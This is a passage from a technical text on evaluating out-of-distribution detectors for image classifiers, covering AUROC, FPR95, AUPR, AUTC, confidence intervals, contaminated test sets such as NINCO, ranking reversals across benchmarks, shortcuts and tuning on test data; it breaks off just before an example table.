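Suppose two detectors both give ID inputs scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. The split detector scores 90% of OOD inputs above every ID input and the other 10% below all of them. The flat detector gives every OOD input a score of 0.9, which is higher than the scores of 90% of ID inputs. Both have an AUROC of 90%.

| Measure | Split detector | Flat detector |
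|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 90% | 90% |
| OOD inputs accepted when 95% of ID inputs pass (FPR95) | 10% | 100% |
| ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs | 100% | 10% |

A threshold of 0.95 accepts 95% of ID inputs, but the flat detector misses every OOD input at that threshold because it scores them all lower. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 lets it catch every OOD input while falsely flagging 10% of ID inputs. No useful threshold lets the split detector catch more than 90% of OOD inputs.

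A short calculation shows how loosely AUROC constrains FPR95. Let $q$ be the share of OOD inputs that pass the FPR95 threshold. Each of them scores below at least 5% of ID inputs, so it loses at least 5% of its pairs, while each flagged OOD input wins at least 95% of its pairs. Therefore

$$0.95\,(1-q)\;\le\;\text{AUROC}\;\le\;1-0.05\,q$$

With an AUROC of 90%, FPR95 can be anything from about 5% to 100%. Even with an AUROC of 99%, FPR95 can still be as high as 20%.

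The ROC curves of the split and flat detectors cross, and Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, advise against comparing full areas in such cases. Partial AUROC instead uses only the part of the curve up to a chosen false-alarm rate $F$. The McClish correction rescales this partial area $a_F$ so that guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%:

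$$\frac12\left[1+\frac{a_F-F^2/2}{F-F^2/2}\right]$$

With $F=0.1$, the split detector has a partial area of 0.09 and a corrected value of 94.7%. The flat detector catches nothing until its false-alarm rate reaches 10%, so its partial area is zero and its corrected value is 47.4%, worse than guessing. Partial AUROC makes the relevant false-alarm rates explicit, but someone still has to choose $F$, and changing it can change the ranking.

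### Papers that swap the positive class

FPR95 has two definitions because papers differ on which class they call positive. In the table above, swapping the classes changes which of the two detectors looks better.

Two papers on graph data give conflicting definitions of FPR95. *What Information Matters?* (2026) defines it as the share of ID inputs that a detector wrongly flags. *GOLD* (2025) first defines it as the share of OOD inputs accepted when 95% of ID inputs pass, then a few lines later describes it as the probability of misclassifying ID inputs. Gutbrod and colleagues treat OOD as positive but set the threshold so that 95% of ID inputs pass. Taken literally, their FPR95 would be 5% for every detector, so they presumably mean the share of OOD inputs accepted. Readers may have to check the evaluation code before comparing FPR95 values across papers.

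### Precision, recall and rare OOD inputs

Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and recall is another name for the detection rate. AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, averages precision over the levels of recall. A common way to compute it is to set the threshold at each OOD score in turn and average the resulting precisions. In the six-image example, precision is 1 at a threshold of 5 and 2/3 at 3.5, so AUPR is 83.3%.

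AUPR depends on the ratio of ID to OOD inputs in the test set. With ten copies of each ID image, the precision at 3.5 would drop to 2/12 and AUPR to 58.3%, while AUROC would remain 87.5%. A random detector has an AUPR about equal to the share of positive inputs, so the choice of positive class matters here as well. For the grammar tagger tested on weblogs, Hendrycks and Gimpel report an AUPR of 88% with newspaper text as the positive class, where random scores would have given 86%, and 30% with weblogs as the positive class, where random scores would have given 14%.

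Researchers often recommend AUPR when positive inputs are rare. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (2015) argued for it, and *GOLD* and *What Information Matters?* still warn that AUROC can be too optimistic when there are few OOD inputs.

Richardson and colleagues tested this by simulating classifiers on 10,000 inputs, of which 1%, 10% or 50% were positive. For a classifier of fixed skill, changing the share of positives left the typical AUROC the same but changed AUPR drastically. Subtracting or dividing by the random baseline did not make AUPRs comparable across different shares. This is a problem for OOD benchmarks, where the share usually reflects only how many images each dataset contains.

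McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, located the difference more exactly. Let $t$ be the score of a random OOD input, $F(t)$ the false-alarm rate at that threshold, $R(t)$ the share of all inputs flagged there, and $\pi$ the share of test inputs that are ID. Then

$$\text{AUROC}=1-\mathbb E_t\big[F(t)\big],\qquad \text{AUPR}=1-\pi\,\mathbb E_t\!\left[\frac{F(t)}{R(t)}\right]$$

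Dividing by $R(t)$ gives false alarms the most weight at high thresholds, where the detector flags few inputs. Suppose four inputs, ranked from highest score to lowest, are ID, OOD, ID, OOD. The AUROC is 25% and the AUPR is 50%. Swapping either the top two or the bottom two raises AUROC to 50%, but AUPR rises to 75% with the top swap and only to 58.3% with the bottom one.

The choice between AUROC and AUPR should therefore depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare OOD inputs are. McDermott and colleagues argue that AUROC suits comparisons of methods without a specific use in mind, because there is then no reason to prefer correcting one mistake over another. If missing an OOD input is the worse error, they recommend giving more weight to mistakes at low scores. AUPR with OOD as the positive class instead gives more weight to mistakes at high scores. Making ID the positive class fits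 their recommendation better, because AUPR then gives the most weight to the OOD inputs that look most familiar.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when OOD inputs are rare, so a high AUROC is not sufficient in practice.

### AUTC and the distance between scores

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, object that AUROC does not measure how far apart the ID and OOD scores are. Two detectors can both have an AUROC of 100% even if one has a wide gap between these scores and the other has hardly any. Humblot-Renaux et al. would choose the detector with the wide gap, because a small error in setting its threshold would misclassify fewer inputs.

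The proposed area under the threshold curve (AUTC) requires scores between 0 and 1. It is the average of the areas under two curves, where lower is better. One curve plots the share of in-distribution inputs flagged against the threshold, and the other plots the share of out-of-distribution inputs accepted.

The first area equals the average ID score $\bar t$, because an ID input with score $t$ counts as flagged at every threshold from 0 to $t$. By the same reasoning, the second area is one minus the average OOD score $\bar s$. So AUTC depends only on two averages:

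$$\text{AUTC}=\frac{1-(\bar s-\bar t)}{2}$$

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that AUTC changes when the scores are transformed. The effect can be large. Dividing the six example scores by 5 gives ID scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and OOD scores of 0.7 and 1:

| Transformation | AUROC | AUTC |
|---|---|---|
| Square root | 87.5% | 38.4% |
| None | 87.5% | 32.5% |
| Square | 87.5% | 27.8% |
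| Fourth power | 87.5% | 26.1% |

Reporting squared instead of plain Mahalanobis distances would improve AUTC here without changing any decision the detector could make. A steeper function that pushes scores of 3 or less towards 0 and scores of 3.5 or more towards 1 (on the original scale) would bring AUTC close to 12.5%. Pushing all scores towards 0, including the highest, would bring it close to 50%, the value for random scores.

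Mahalanobis scores have no upper limit, so computing AUTC requires rescaling them. Dividing by the largest score would let one extreme image determine the result. If that image scored a hundred times higher than each of several thousand others, AUTC would be close to 50% however well the detector ranked the images.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared ODIN with SNGP, a network designed to preserve distances between inputs, using CIFAR-10 as the training data:

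| OOD data | AUROC, ODIN | AUROC, SNGP | AUTC, ODIN | AUTC, SNGP | FPR95, ODIN | FPR95, SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 99.1% | 97.4% | 33.6% | 26.4% | 4.3% | 14.1% |
| LSUN scenes | 97.9% | 99.1% | 35.2% | 16.1% | 11.4% | 5.0% |
| SVHN | 89.9% | 99.1% | 40.4% | 18.3% | 50.9% | 5.0% |

On TinyImageNet, SNGP has a better AUTC than ODIN but accepts more than three times as many OOD images. SNGP was also more sensitive to the threshold. Switching to a threshold chosen on CIFAR-100 changed the share of OOD images it accepted by 11 points, compared with 4 points for ODIN. The concern about sensitive thresholds is reasonable, but a gap of 0.1 is hard to interpret without knowing how much the scores normally vary.

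Zhang and Du (2026), in *Bounded AUKS*, try to account for that variation in systems that look for defects in photographs of manufactured objects by scoring each pixel. They start with AUKS, the average anomalous score minus the average normal score. They reject this full-range version because its rankings disagreed with the other metrics and with the visible quality of the results. On one benchmark, AUKS ranked SuperSimpleNet first of ten models, while AUROC ranked it sixth. These disagreements also count against AUTC, which equals $(1-\text{AUKS})/2$ and therefore ranks detectors identically.

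Bounded AUKS averages the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate over a limited range of thresholds. The range starts at the normal scores' median plus twice their median absolute deviation, and ends where a model of the highest normal scores predicts a 1% false-alarm rate. Because the range scales with the normal scores, multiplying all scores by a constant does not change the result, but squaring them can.

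In one example, three models had AUROCs between 95.1% and 95.4%, while their Bounded AUKS ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 and matched the visual quality of their defect maps. Zhang and Du do not test whether Bounded AUKS predicts performance at a threshold fixed in advance, a test that would give stronger evidence than selected pictures.

### When the OOD label is the wrong target

AUROC measures how well the score separates OOD images from ID images, but a user may care more about whether the classifier's answer is right. Suppose the classifier mislabels the ID image that scores 4 in the six-image example. That image and the two OOD images then have the only wrong answers and the three highest scores, so the score separates wrong answers from right ones perfectly. The AUROC for OOD detection is still only 87.5%, because the mislabelled ID image scores higher than one of the OOD images.

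Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, propose measuring the classifier's error rate on accepted inputs, averaged over all thresholds. When they compared detectors across many kinds of failure, the softmax baseline did best overall. Their measure suits a system that only has to avoid wrong answers, but it is less suitable where an unfamiliar input matters in itself, such as a new disease in a medical scan.

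Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, similarly found that some of the fourteen methods they compared for estimating what a model does not know ranked near the top on one task and near the bottom on another. The tasks included OOD detection and finding inputs where the model does worse than the best possible predictor. They point out that the best score for OOD detection is the density ratio $p_{\text{OOD}}(x)/p_{\text{ID}}(x)$, which does not involve the classifier. This ratio depends on the chosen OOD data, so a score that is ideal for one OOD dataset may not be ideal for another.

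AUROC can also reflect differences unrelated to novelty. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tested detectors on a simulated spacecraft landing and labelled the later time steps of undisturbed runs as OOD. One detector still reached an AUROC of 81.2%, presumably because its scores drift during any landing. When scores were compared at matching times, its overall AUROC on actual disturbances was only 53.9%.

AUROC and FPR95 leave out inputs that have no score. An object detector has to propose an object before anyone can judge whether the object is familiar, so these metrics don't count unfamiliar objects that the detector never proposes. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) shows street-scene detectors ignoring unfamiliar objects in this way.

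### Sampling error

An AUROC from a finite test set is an estimate. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives its approximate standard error. *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a study of patients with acute lung failure, uses it to check that a sample is large enough. For an AUROC of $A$ with $m$ OOD and $n$ ID inputs,

$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{A(1-A)+(m-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{mn}$$

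$$Q_1=\frac{A}{2-A},\qquad Q_2=\frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

Here $Q_1$ approximates the probability that two random OOD inputs both outrank one random ID input, and $Q_2$ the probability that one random OOD input outranks two random ID inputs. With $A=0.90$, $m=200$ and $n=1{,}000$, $Q_1$ is 0.818, $Q_2$ is 0.853, and the standard error is 0.0149. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 87.1% to 92.9%.

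A small OOD dataset gives an imprecise AUROC, however many ID inputs are used. Here, most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 OOD inputs, so even unlimited ID inputs would only reduce the standard error to 0.0146.

The formula's values for $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ assume particular shapes for the score distributions. With the same numbers of inputs, the true standard error is 0.021 for the split detector and 0.0095 for the flat detector, although both have an AUROC of 90%.

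The bootstrap avoids this assumption. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), which proposes an OOD detector for images, draws 10,000 samples with replacement from its test inputs, keeping the ratio of ID to OOD inputs fixed. It computes the AUROC of each sample and takes the range between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the interval.

### Comparing detectors on the same inputs

Two detectors scored on the same test images tend to find the same images difficult, so their sampling errors partly cancel. If each AUROC has a standard error $\text{SE}$ and the two estimates have correlation $r$, the standard error of their difference is

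$$\text{SE}\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

If two AUROC estimates each have a standard error of 0.0149, the standard error of their difference is 0.021 if they are independent, 0.0094 if their correlation is $r=0.8$, and 0.0047 if $r=0.95$. A gap of 0.02 could easily be chance in the first case, is just significant at the 5% level in the second, and is more than four standard errors in the third.

DeLong's test estimates this correlation from the scores. For every OOD input it computes $V_i$, the share of ID inputs that the OOD input outranks. For every ID input it computes $W_j$, the share of OOD inputs that outrank it. Writing $\Delta V_i$ and $\Delta W_j$ for the differences between the two detectors on each input, the variance of the AUROC difference is approximately

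$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\Delta V)}{m}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\Delta W)}{n}$$

The test divides the AUROC difference by the square root of this variance and compares the result with a standard normal distribution. A paired bootstrap serves the same purpose by scoring each resampled set with both detectors and recording the difference in AUROC.

*Pinocchio* (2026), on uncertainty estimates for language models, makes significance claims only for methods scored on the same 1,953 examples, which excludes two methods scored on only 1,376 of them. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) instead compares separate confidence intervals and finds that the leading method's interval overlaps with a competitor's on every dataset. It rightly avoids declaring a winner, but overlapping intervals do not rule out a real difference, and a paired test might find one.

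Detecting a small difference in AUROC requires a large test set, even with pairing. Emir, Can and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, calculated that an 80% chance of detecting an increase in AUROC from 80% to 82% requires between 909 and 3,709 cases per group, depending on the correlation and the type of score. When many detectors are tested, some will look significantly different by chance, as Nicholls (2014) points out in *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1*. A benchmark of forty detectors therefore needs a stricter criterion for significance than a single comparison does.

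All these intervals cover only the uncertainty from having a limited number of test inputs. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements by language models, states that its bootstrap does not repeat the text generation, labelling or detector fitting. Intervals for image detectors usually leave out the variation from retraining the network and choosing other OOD datasets. They also don't correct for wrongly labelled test images.

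The usual formulas also treat the test inputs as independent. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* warns that these formulas can understate the uncertainty when one patient contributes several lesions. The same applies to the surgical video frames in Gutbrod and colleagues' benchmark, since thousands of frames may come from only a few operations. Resampling whole operations instead of single frames would give a more accurate interval, probably a much wider one.

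## How test datasets and tuning change the ranking

A confidence interval describes how much an AUROC would vary with other images from the same datasets. Changing the datasets can shift the AUROC much more and reverse which of two detectors looks better. Wrong OOD labels can have the same effects, as can tuning a detector on examples of the OOD data it will be tested on.

### ImageNet objects in OOD test sets

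An image is OOD for an ImageNet classifier only if it shows no object from the thousand classes, even in the background. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked whether the usual test sets meet this condition. They drew 400 random images from each set and looked through them for ImageNet objects, ignoring unclear cases. Some of the results:

| Test set | Share of images with ImageNet objects |
|---|---|
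| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-Hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

With 400 images, each share has a sampling error of up to about five points either way. Places and Species may therefore be equally contaminated, but the gap between Places and OpenImage-O is too large to be due to chance.

Some of this contamination comes from whole classes that overlap. Places has a class of hayfields, for example, and hay is an ImageNet class. The rest comes from ImageNet objects that happen to appear in a picture. Many pictures in the "striped" category of Textures show a zebra, and a photograph of a table knife may include a plate. Removing overlapping classes doesn't fix this incidental contamination. After other researchers dropped four categories from Textures, such as "honeycombed", 20% of the remaining images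 still showed ImageNet objects.

Several of the test sets take their images from ImageNet-21K, where class names are an unreliable way to tell whether images are out of distribution. For example, the class "police dog" is not listed as a kind of German shepherd, but most of its photographs show German shepherds, which are an ImageNet-1K class.

### A perfect detector on a contaminated set

Suppose a share $c$ of the images labelled OOD are really ID, and a detector scores them like any other ID image, as it should. If it also ranks every real OOD image above every ID image, then

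$$\text{AUROC}=(1-c)+\frac c2=1-\frac c2,\qquad \text{FPR95}=0.95\,c$$

With 10% contamination, this perfect detector gets an AUROC of 95% and an FPR95 of 9.5%. It would get 79.2% and 39.5% on SSB-Hard, and about 70% and 57% on Places. The same formulas apply to embeddings that have lost the difference between ID and OOD inputs, but here the errors come from the labels.

The same method can roughly correct published error rates. Janiak and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 75.9% on SSB-Hard for a pretrained ViT. If the detector accepted as in-distribution 95% of the SSB-Hard images that contain ImageNet objects, its FPR95 on the real OOD images was about 62%.

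Contamination can also reverse a ranking, because a detector can gain by wrongly rejecting ID images. If $A$ is its AUROC on the real OOD images and $B$ its AUROC on the mislabelled ones, the measured value is

$$(1-c)A+cB$$

Suppose a fraction $c = 40\%$ of the images labelled out-of-distribution in a test set are actually in-distribution. The measured AUROC is then $(1-c)A + cB$, where $A$ is the detector's AUROC on the correctly labelled out-of-distribution images and $B$ is its AUROC on the mislabelled ones. A good detector with $A = 95\%$ and $B = 50\%$ has a measured AUROC of 77%. A worse detector with $A = 85\%$ that also tends to reject the mislabelled images, with $B = 75\%$, has a measured AUROC of 81%.

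Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a flying fox with oranges, an ImageNet class, in the background. A ViT recognised the oranges with high confidence, so the softmax baseline accepted the image, which the test counted as an error. A ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, so the same baseline rejected the image, which the test counted as correct.

They also scored the same 400 images with a ViT before and after removing those that contained ImageNet objects. On Species, the removal lowered FPR95 by 25.6 points for the softmax baseline and 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis score. On Places, the drops were 19.6 and 26.3 points. Contamination had therefore made the Mahalanobis score's advantage look smaller. Over 85% of one strong detector's apparent errors on Species were images that contained an ImageNet object.

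### Building NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that building a clean and difficult OOD set for ImageNet requires checking every image by hand. Automatic filtering would need a detector that can already do the task the set is meant to test.

NINCO's creators chose 35 candidate classes from Species and the others from collections of food, scenes, household objects and web photographs. They checked each class against dictionary definitions and biological classifications. They excluded the Sumatran orangutan because "orangutan" is one of the names of an ImageNet class, even though another name for that class refers only to the Bornean species. The northern elephant seal remained a candidate because it has no external ears and so does not belong to ImageNet's sea lion class.

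Then they inspected each image, with a ViT's five most likely ImageNet classes shown beside it to remind them what to look for. They removed every image that contained or might contain an ImageNet object, and those that did not show the intended class, such as pictures of animal tracks. A person always made the final decision, but the display may have slightly favoured ViTs in later comparisons, because objects that the network recognised were easier to notice and remove.

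Bitterwolf and colleagues chose NINCO's 64 classes for variety and difficulty. The classes are not a random sample of unfamiliar things, and no such sample is possible. An FPR95 on NINCO is useful for comparing detectors, but it doesn't estimate how many errors a detector will make in any particular use.

### The unit tests

NINCO comes with 17 tests on synthetic images, which Bitterwolf and colleagues call "unit tests". Each test has 400 images that match the sizes and file formats of real ImageNet images. They report the number of failed tests separately from the results on photographs. An average over thousands of photographs would hide a detector's failure on black images, which a camera with a blocked lens could easily produce.

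The tests have to be quite specific. On a pretrained ViT, ViM, a detector that combines the small-variance directions of the embedding with the logits, accepted all the white images and 46% of the grey ones. It accepted none of the black images and only 0.5% of a set with one random colour per image, so a developer who tested only the random colours would have missed the problem.

Good results on photographs did not predict good results on these tests. ViM and the Mahalanobis score each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks, partly because of short embeddings. A simpler score that uses only the angle between an embedding and the classes failed several tests on just seven networks.

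### Rankings on NINCO and on the older sets

Bitterwolf and colleagues compared detectors' average FPR95 on NINCO with their average on the older, contaminated sets. For one pretrained ViT, switching from the older sets to NINCO changed the best detector from ViM to the Mahalanobis score and moved the relative Mahalanobis score from sixth place to second. When they used only the softmax baseline and varied the network, CLIP-pretrained ViTs were best on the older sets, but a ConvNeXt did better on NINCO.

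Some of these changes may be due to NINCO's different classes rather than to contamination. The before-and-after test on Species and Places is better evidence of contamination's effect, because only the mislabelled images differed. Bitterwolf and colleagues also published the 2,715 clean images from their survey of eleven older sets. Results varied between the cleaned sets, but the overall conclusions about methods and networks were similar to those on NINCO.

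Choosing images by difficulty can also distort a ranking. ImageNet-O consists of images to which a ResNet-50 gave high confidence, which puts the softmax baseline at a disadvantage. A detector that beats the baseline on ImageNet-O may only be making different mistakes. Researchers still use this set, which also has 20% contamination. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested their new score on ImageNet-O as well as on NINCO and ImageNet-OOD.

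### Sixteen pairs of datasets

Even clean test sets can give different rankings. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared detectors on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. Every test used a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN. The OOD data included celebrity faces and scenes, and none of the detectors saw OOD examples beforehand. They included their own detector, POD, which averages the squared Euclidean distances from an embedding to a number of training embeddings of each class.

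They also repeated the whole comparison with only 10% of the training images. The table counts the pairs on which the first detector had the higher AUROC:

| Comparison | All training data | 10% of training data |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis better than softmax | 14 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis better than ODIN | 12 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis better than POD | 12 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
| ODIN better than softmax | 14 of 16 | 13 of 16 |

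No detector won every time, as the title suggests. But with all the training data, the Mahalanobis score won fairly often, so "no true state of the art" is a little strong for the first column. The 16 pairs are not independent evidence, because they share three training sets. The second column is worse for the Mahalanobis score, which lost to ODIN there on most pairs. Tajwar and colleagues attribute these losses to the covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate from few images.

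They built two toy datasets to show that such reversals do not depend on details of the networks. Each has two classes of points in a plane. They compared the softmax baseline, applied to a linear classifier, with a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training point. Both methods classify new ID points perfectly.

In the first dataset, the OOD points lie far from both the training data and the class boundary. Softmax confidence keeps rising with distance from the boundary, so the OOD points get higher confidence than the ID points. The softmax baseline has an AUROC of 0%, and the distance detector has an AUROC of 100%.

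The second dataset has OOD points close to the boundary, where confidence is low, so the softmax baseline reaches 100%. However, the training data are spread out and include a few outliers right next to the OOD points, so the distance detector gets only 32.5%, which is worse than guessing.

These two kinds of novelty match points $B$ and $A$ in the two-class example. The softmax baseline misses a point far out to the side of one class, and a distance-based detector can miss a point between the classes. The ranking of the two detectors therefore depends on how many OOD inputs of each kind the test contains.

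### No single winner in OpenOOD

Zhang and colleagues got a similar result in a larger comparison, *OpenOOD v1.5*, where no detector was consistently best across the four training sets. The table shows AUROCs for five post-hoc detectors, using a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. ASH prunes and rescales the network's activations.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
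|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% | 92.2% | 77.0% | 86.4% |
| Softmax baseline | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |

The nearest-neighbour score ranked first of 20 post-hoc detectors on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10, but 15th of 19 on near-OOD data for ImageNet. ASH ranked 16th on the CIFAR-10 data and first on the ImageNet data. The networks also differed between the two comparisons, so the table doesn't show how much of the change in ranking came from the networks and how much from the datasets.

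The softmax baseline beats the Mahalanobis score in all four columns, as well as on CIFAR-100 and a 200-class version of ImageNet. In Tajwar and colleagues' tests, the Mahalanobis score won 14 times out of 16. Both groups tuned without using the test data, but they used different networks and different OOD sets, and Tajwar and colleagues kept the 2018 detector's change to the input image. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, so neither paper settles the question on its own.

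Contamination affects this benchmark too. Half of the near-OOD average for ImageNet comes from SSB-Hard, so a perfect detector that accepted the mislabelled images would average only about 89.6%. The best result Zhang and colleagues report is 82.2%, from ASH on a network trained with altered copies of the images. The gap to perfect detection is therefore about 7 points, rather than the 18 it appears to be.

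For the far-OOD group, the same calculation gives about 94.5% for a perfect detector, or 95.4% if the four overlapping categories of Textures are left out. The same combination of ASH and altered training images reached 96.1%. A detector can only exceed the perfect value by rejecting some images that show ImageNet objects. The margin is small enough that errors in the estimated contamination rates could explain it, but differences of about a point at the top of this ranking are clearly weak evidence that one detector is better than another.

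There is also no consistent winner in the newer benchmarks described earlier, either on the medical images of Gutbrod and colleagues (2025) or across the 56 training recipes of *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026). *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) comes closest, since Mahalanobis-type scores rank at or near the top on every network, but the best variant may differ between networks.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a difference between two datasets that lets a detector separate them without recognising any new class. Suppose all the ID photographs are sharp and all the OOD photographs are blurry because they were enlarged from thumbnails. A program that measures only blur would have an AUROC of 100%. It would also reject a blurry photograph of a dog, even if dogs were a training class, and accept a sharp photograph of an animal from a new class. Differences in colour, lighting and artistic style can also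 be shortcuts.

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* used a common benchmark with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, as the training data. It scored images using only simple statistics from the network's early layers, which mostly reflect appearance. This score beat all the earlier detectors and was nearly perfect on every measure. A near-perfect AUROC on such a test is therefore no evidence that a detector can recognise new classes.

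Some test sets contain even cruder shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues left out LSUN-R and TIN-R, two sets of resized photographs popular in early papers, because resizing had left obvious artifacts in the images. They also checked the test sets used in over a hundred papers and found that several papers used unrealistic or problematic data.

The simplest way to avoid shortcuts is to split one dataset, for example by training on six of the CIFAR-10 classes and using the other four as OOD data. The two groups then differ little except in their classes. Zhang and colleagues object that this leaves very few classes in each group, which makes the problem less realistic.

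*ImageNet-OOD* does something similar on a larger scale, using images from ImageNet-21K after excluding by hand the classes that overlap with ImageNet's in meaning or appearance. With style held roughly constant, the improvements claimed for many modern detectors disappeared. Many of the detectors responded more to changes in style than to new classes.

ImageNet-OOD selects whole classes from ImageNet-21K, which is also the source of several of the contaminated sets, and its images can still have objects from the in-distribution classes in the background. NINCO has cleaner labels but less control over style. Because the two sets have different weaknesses, doing well on both is stronger evidence for a detector than doing well on only one.

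### Adding restyled images of known classes

Full-spectrum tests keep the OOD images unchanged and instead add altered or newly collected images of the known classes to the ID set. In the ImageNet test, this lowered the softmax baseline's AUROC by 15 points. The table also includes two other detectors that Zhang and colleagues ran in the same test. GradNorm scores an image by the size of a gradient in the network, and SHE compares the image's embedding with a stored pattern for the predicted class.

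| Detector | Near, standard | Near, full-spectrum | Far, standard | Far, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 76.0% | 60.8% | 85.2% | 72.3% |
| GradNorm | 73.0% | 62.7% | 90.3% | 83.5% |
| SHE | 73.8% | 61.2% | 90.9% | 83.0% |

On near-OOD data, the softmax baseline fell from first of the three in the standard test to last in the full-spectrum test. Most of the detectors in the benchmark lost more than ten points. MOS, a training method that first sorts the classes into broader groups, lost the least, falling from 72.9% to 66.2%. It scored below the softmax baseline in the standard test but well above it in the full-spectrum test.

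Zhang and colleagues argue that a detector should accept all images of known classes in new styles, such as a restyled dog, partly because a classifier that can handle new styles is of little use if the detector rejects them. But the classifier tested here does not handle them very well. Its accuracy was 76.2% on the standard images and 54.4% when the additional full-spectrum images were included. Rejecting some of those additional images would prevent wrong answers, even though each rejection counts against the detector in full-spectrum AUROC. Full-spectrum AUROC is the right measure of whether a detector recognises new classes, but not of whether it protects users from errors.

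Another limitation of the design is that only the ID images change style, so the ID and OOD images still differ in style, but in the opposite direction. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) addresses this with ImageNet-FS-X, which also includes restyled images of known classes but matches the styles of the ID and OOD images, so a detector gets neither an advantage nor a penalty for using style to separate them.

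### Tuning on the data to be rejected

Lee and colleagues tuned their full 2018 detector on images from the same OOD dataset they tested it on, though they used different images for tuning and testing.

Kamoi and Kobayashi measured how much this matters. For two networks trained on CIFAR-100, the table gives the detector's AUROCs on TinyImageNet (small photographs of objects) and LSUN (scenes) after four kinds of tuning. The last kind used adversarial images made from the ID images instead of an OOD dataset.

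| Network and test data | Tuned on the test dataset | Tuned on SVHN | Tuned on the other photo dataset | Tuned on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, TinyImageNet | 97.4% | 71.9% | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| DenseNet, LSUN | 97.9% | 68.8% | 97.9% | 98.0% |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 98.2% | 58.4% | 98.0% | 76.3% |
| ResNet, LSUN | 98.2% | 43.4% | 98.4% | 65.4% |

Tuning on house numbers instead of TinyImageNet lowered the DenseNet's AUROC on TinyImageNet by more than 25 points. With the ResNet, the detector did worse than guessing on LSUN.

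The ranking also changed with the tuning dataset. ODIN, like the Mahalanobis detector, has settings to tune. On the ResNet with LSUN, ODIN reached 85.6% when tuned on LSUN, nearly 13 points behind the Mahalanobis detector. When both were tuned on SVHN, ODIN reached 51.7% and was 8 points ahead. The marginal Mahalanobis score, which ignores class labels, did best of the three with 76.7%.

Tuning on a different dataset is not always harmful, as the fourth column shows. TinyImageNet and LSUN worked equally well as tuning data for each other, and detectors tuned on either still reached 91% to 93% on SVHN. One possible reason is that the two sets share resizing artifacts. Early papers often used resized versions of both, and if Kamoi and Kobayashi did too, the layer weights may have been tuned to detect those artifacts. In that case even the fourth column is too optimistic, because an unfamiliar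 dataset would not have the same artifacts.

Zhang and colleagues tune every detector on separate OOD images whose classes don't appear in the test data. With this tuning, their multi-layer version of the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 46.3% on near-OOD data and 66.0% on far-OOD data for CIFAR-100. Both figures are far below the 97% from the 2018 setup, though other differences between the setups may also have contributed.

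Their rules do not remove the problem entirely. The tuning images for ImageNet come from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the three far-OOD test sets, although the tuning and test classes differ. The first version of OpenOOD had a more serious flaw, because some of the classes used to train detectors on OOD examples also appeared in the test.

A detector trained on OOD examples may also rank higher when the test data resemble those examples. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, the outlier exposure method trained the CIFAR-100 network on photographs from 597 other classes. Its near-OOD AUROC was 88.3%, compared with 80.3% for the softmax baseline, but one of the near-OOD test sets resembles those photographs. On the far-OOD sets, which do not resemble them, its AUROC was 81.4%, and several methods that had used no OOD examples scored higher.

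A developer without suitable OOD images can tune a detector on artificial OOD examples. Liang and colleagues propose a score with one setting, the number of logits to compare with the largest. To choose it, they take at most 100 ID images, blend the images' embeddings, and add noise to imitate OOD inputs. This avoids tuning on the test data, but it works only if the imitations resemble real OOD inputs in the ways that affect the score.

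The plain Mahalanobis score on the last embedding has no parameters of its own to tune, which is an underrated advantage. The researcher still chooses the network, the layer and whether to normalise, and making any of these choices after looking at OOD results is also tuning.

### What an average hides

Suppose two detectors have these AUROCs on four OOD datasets:

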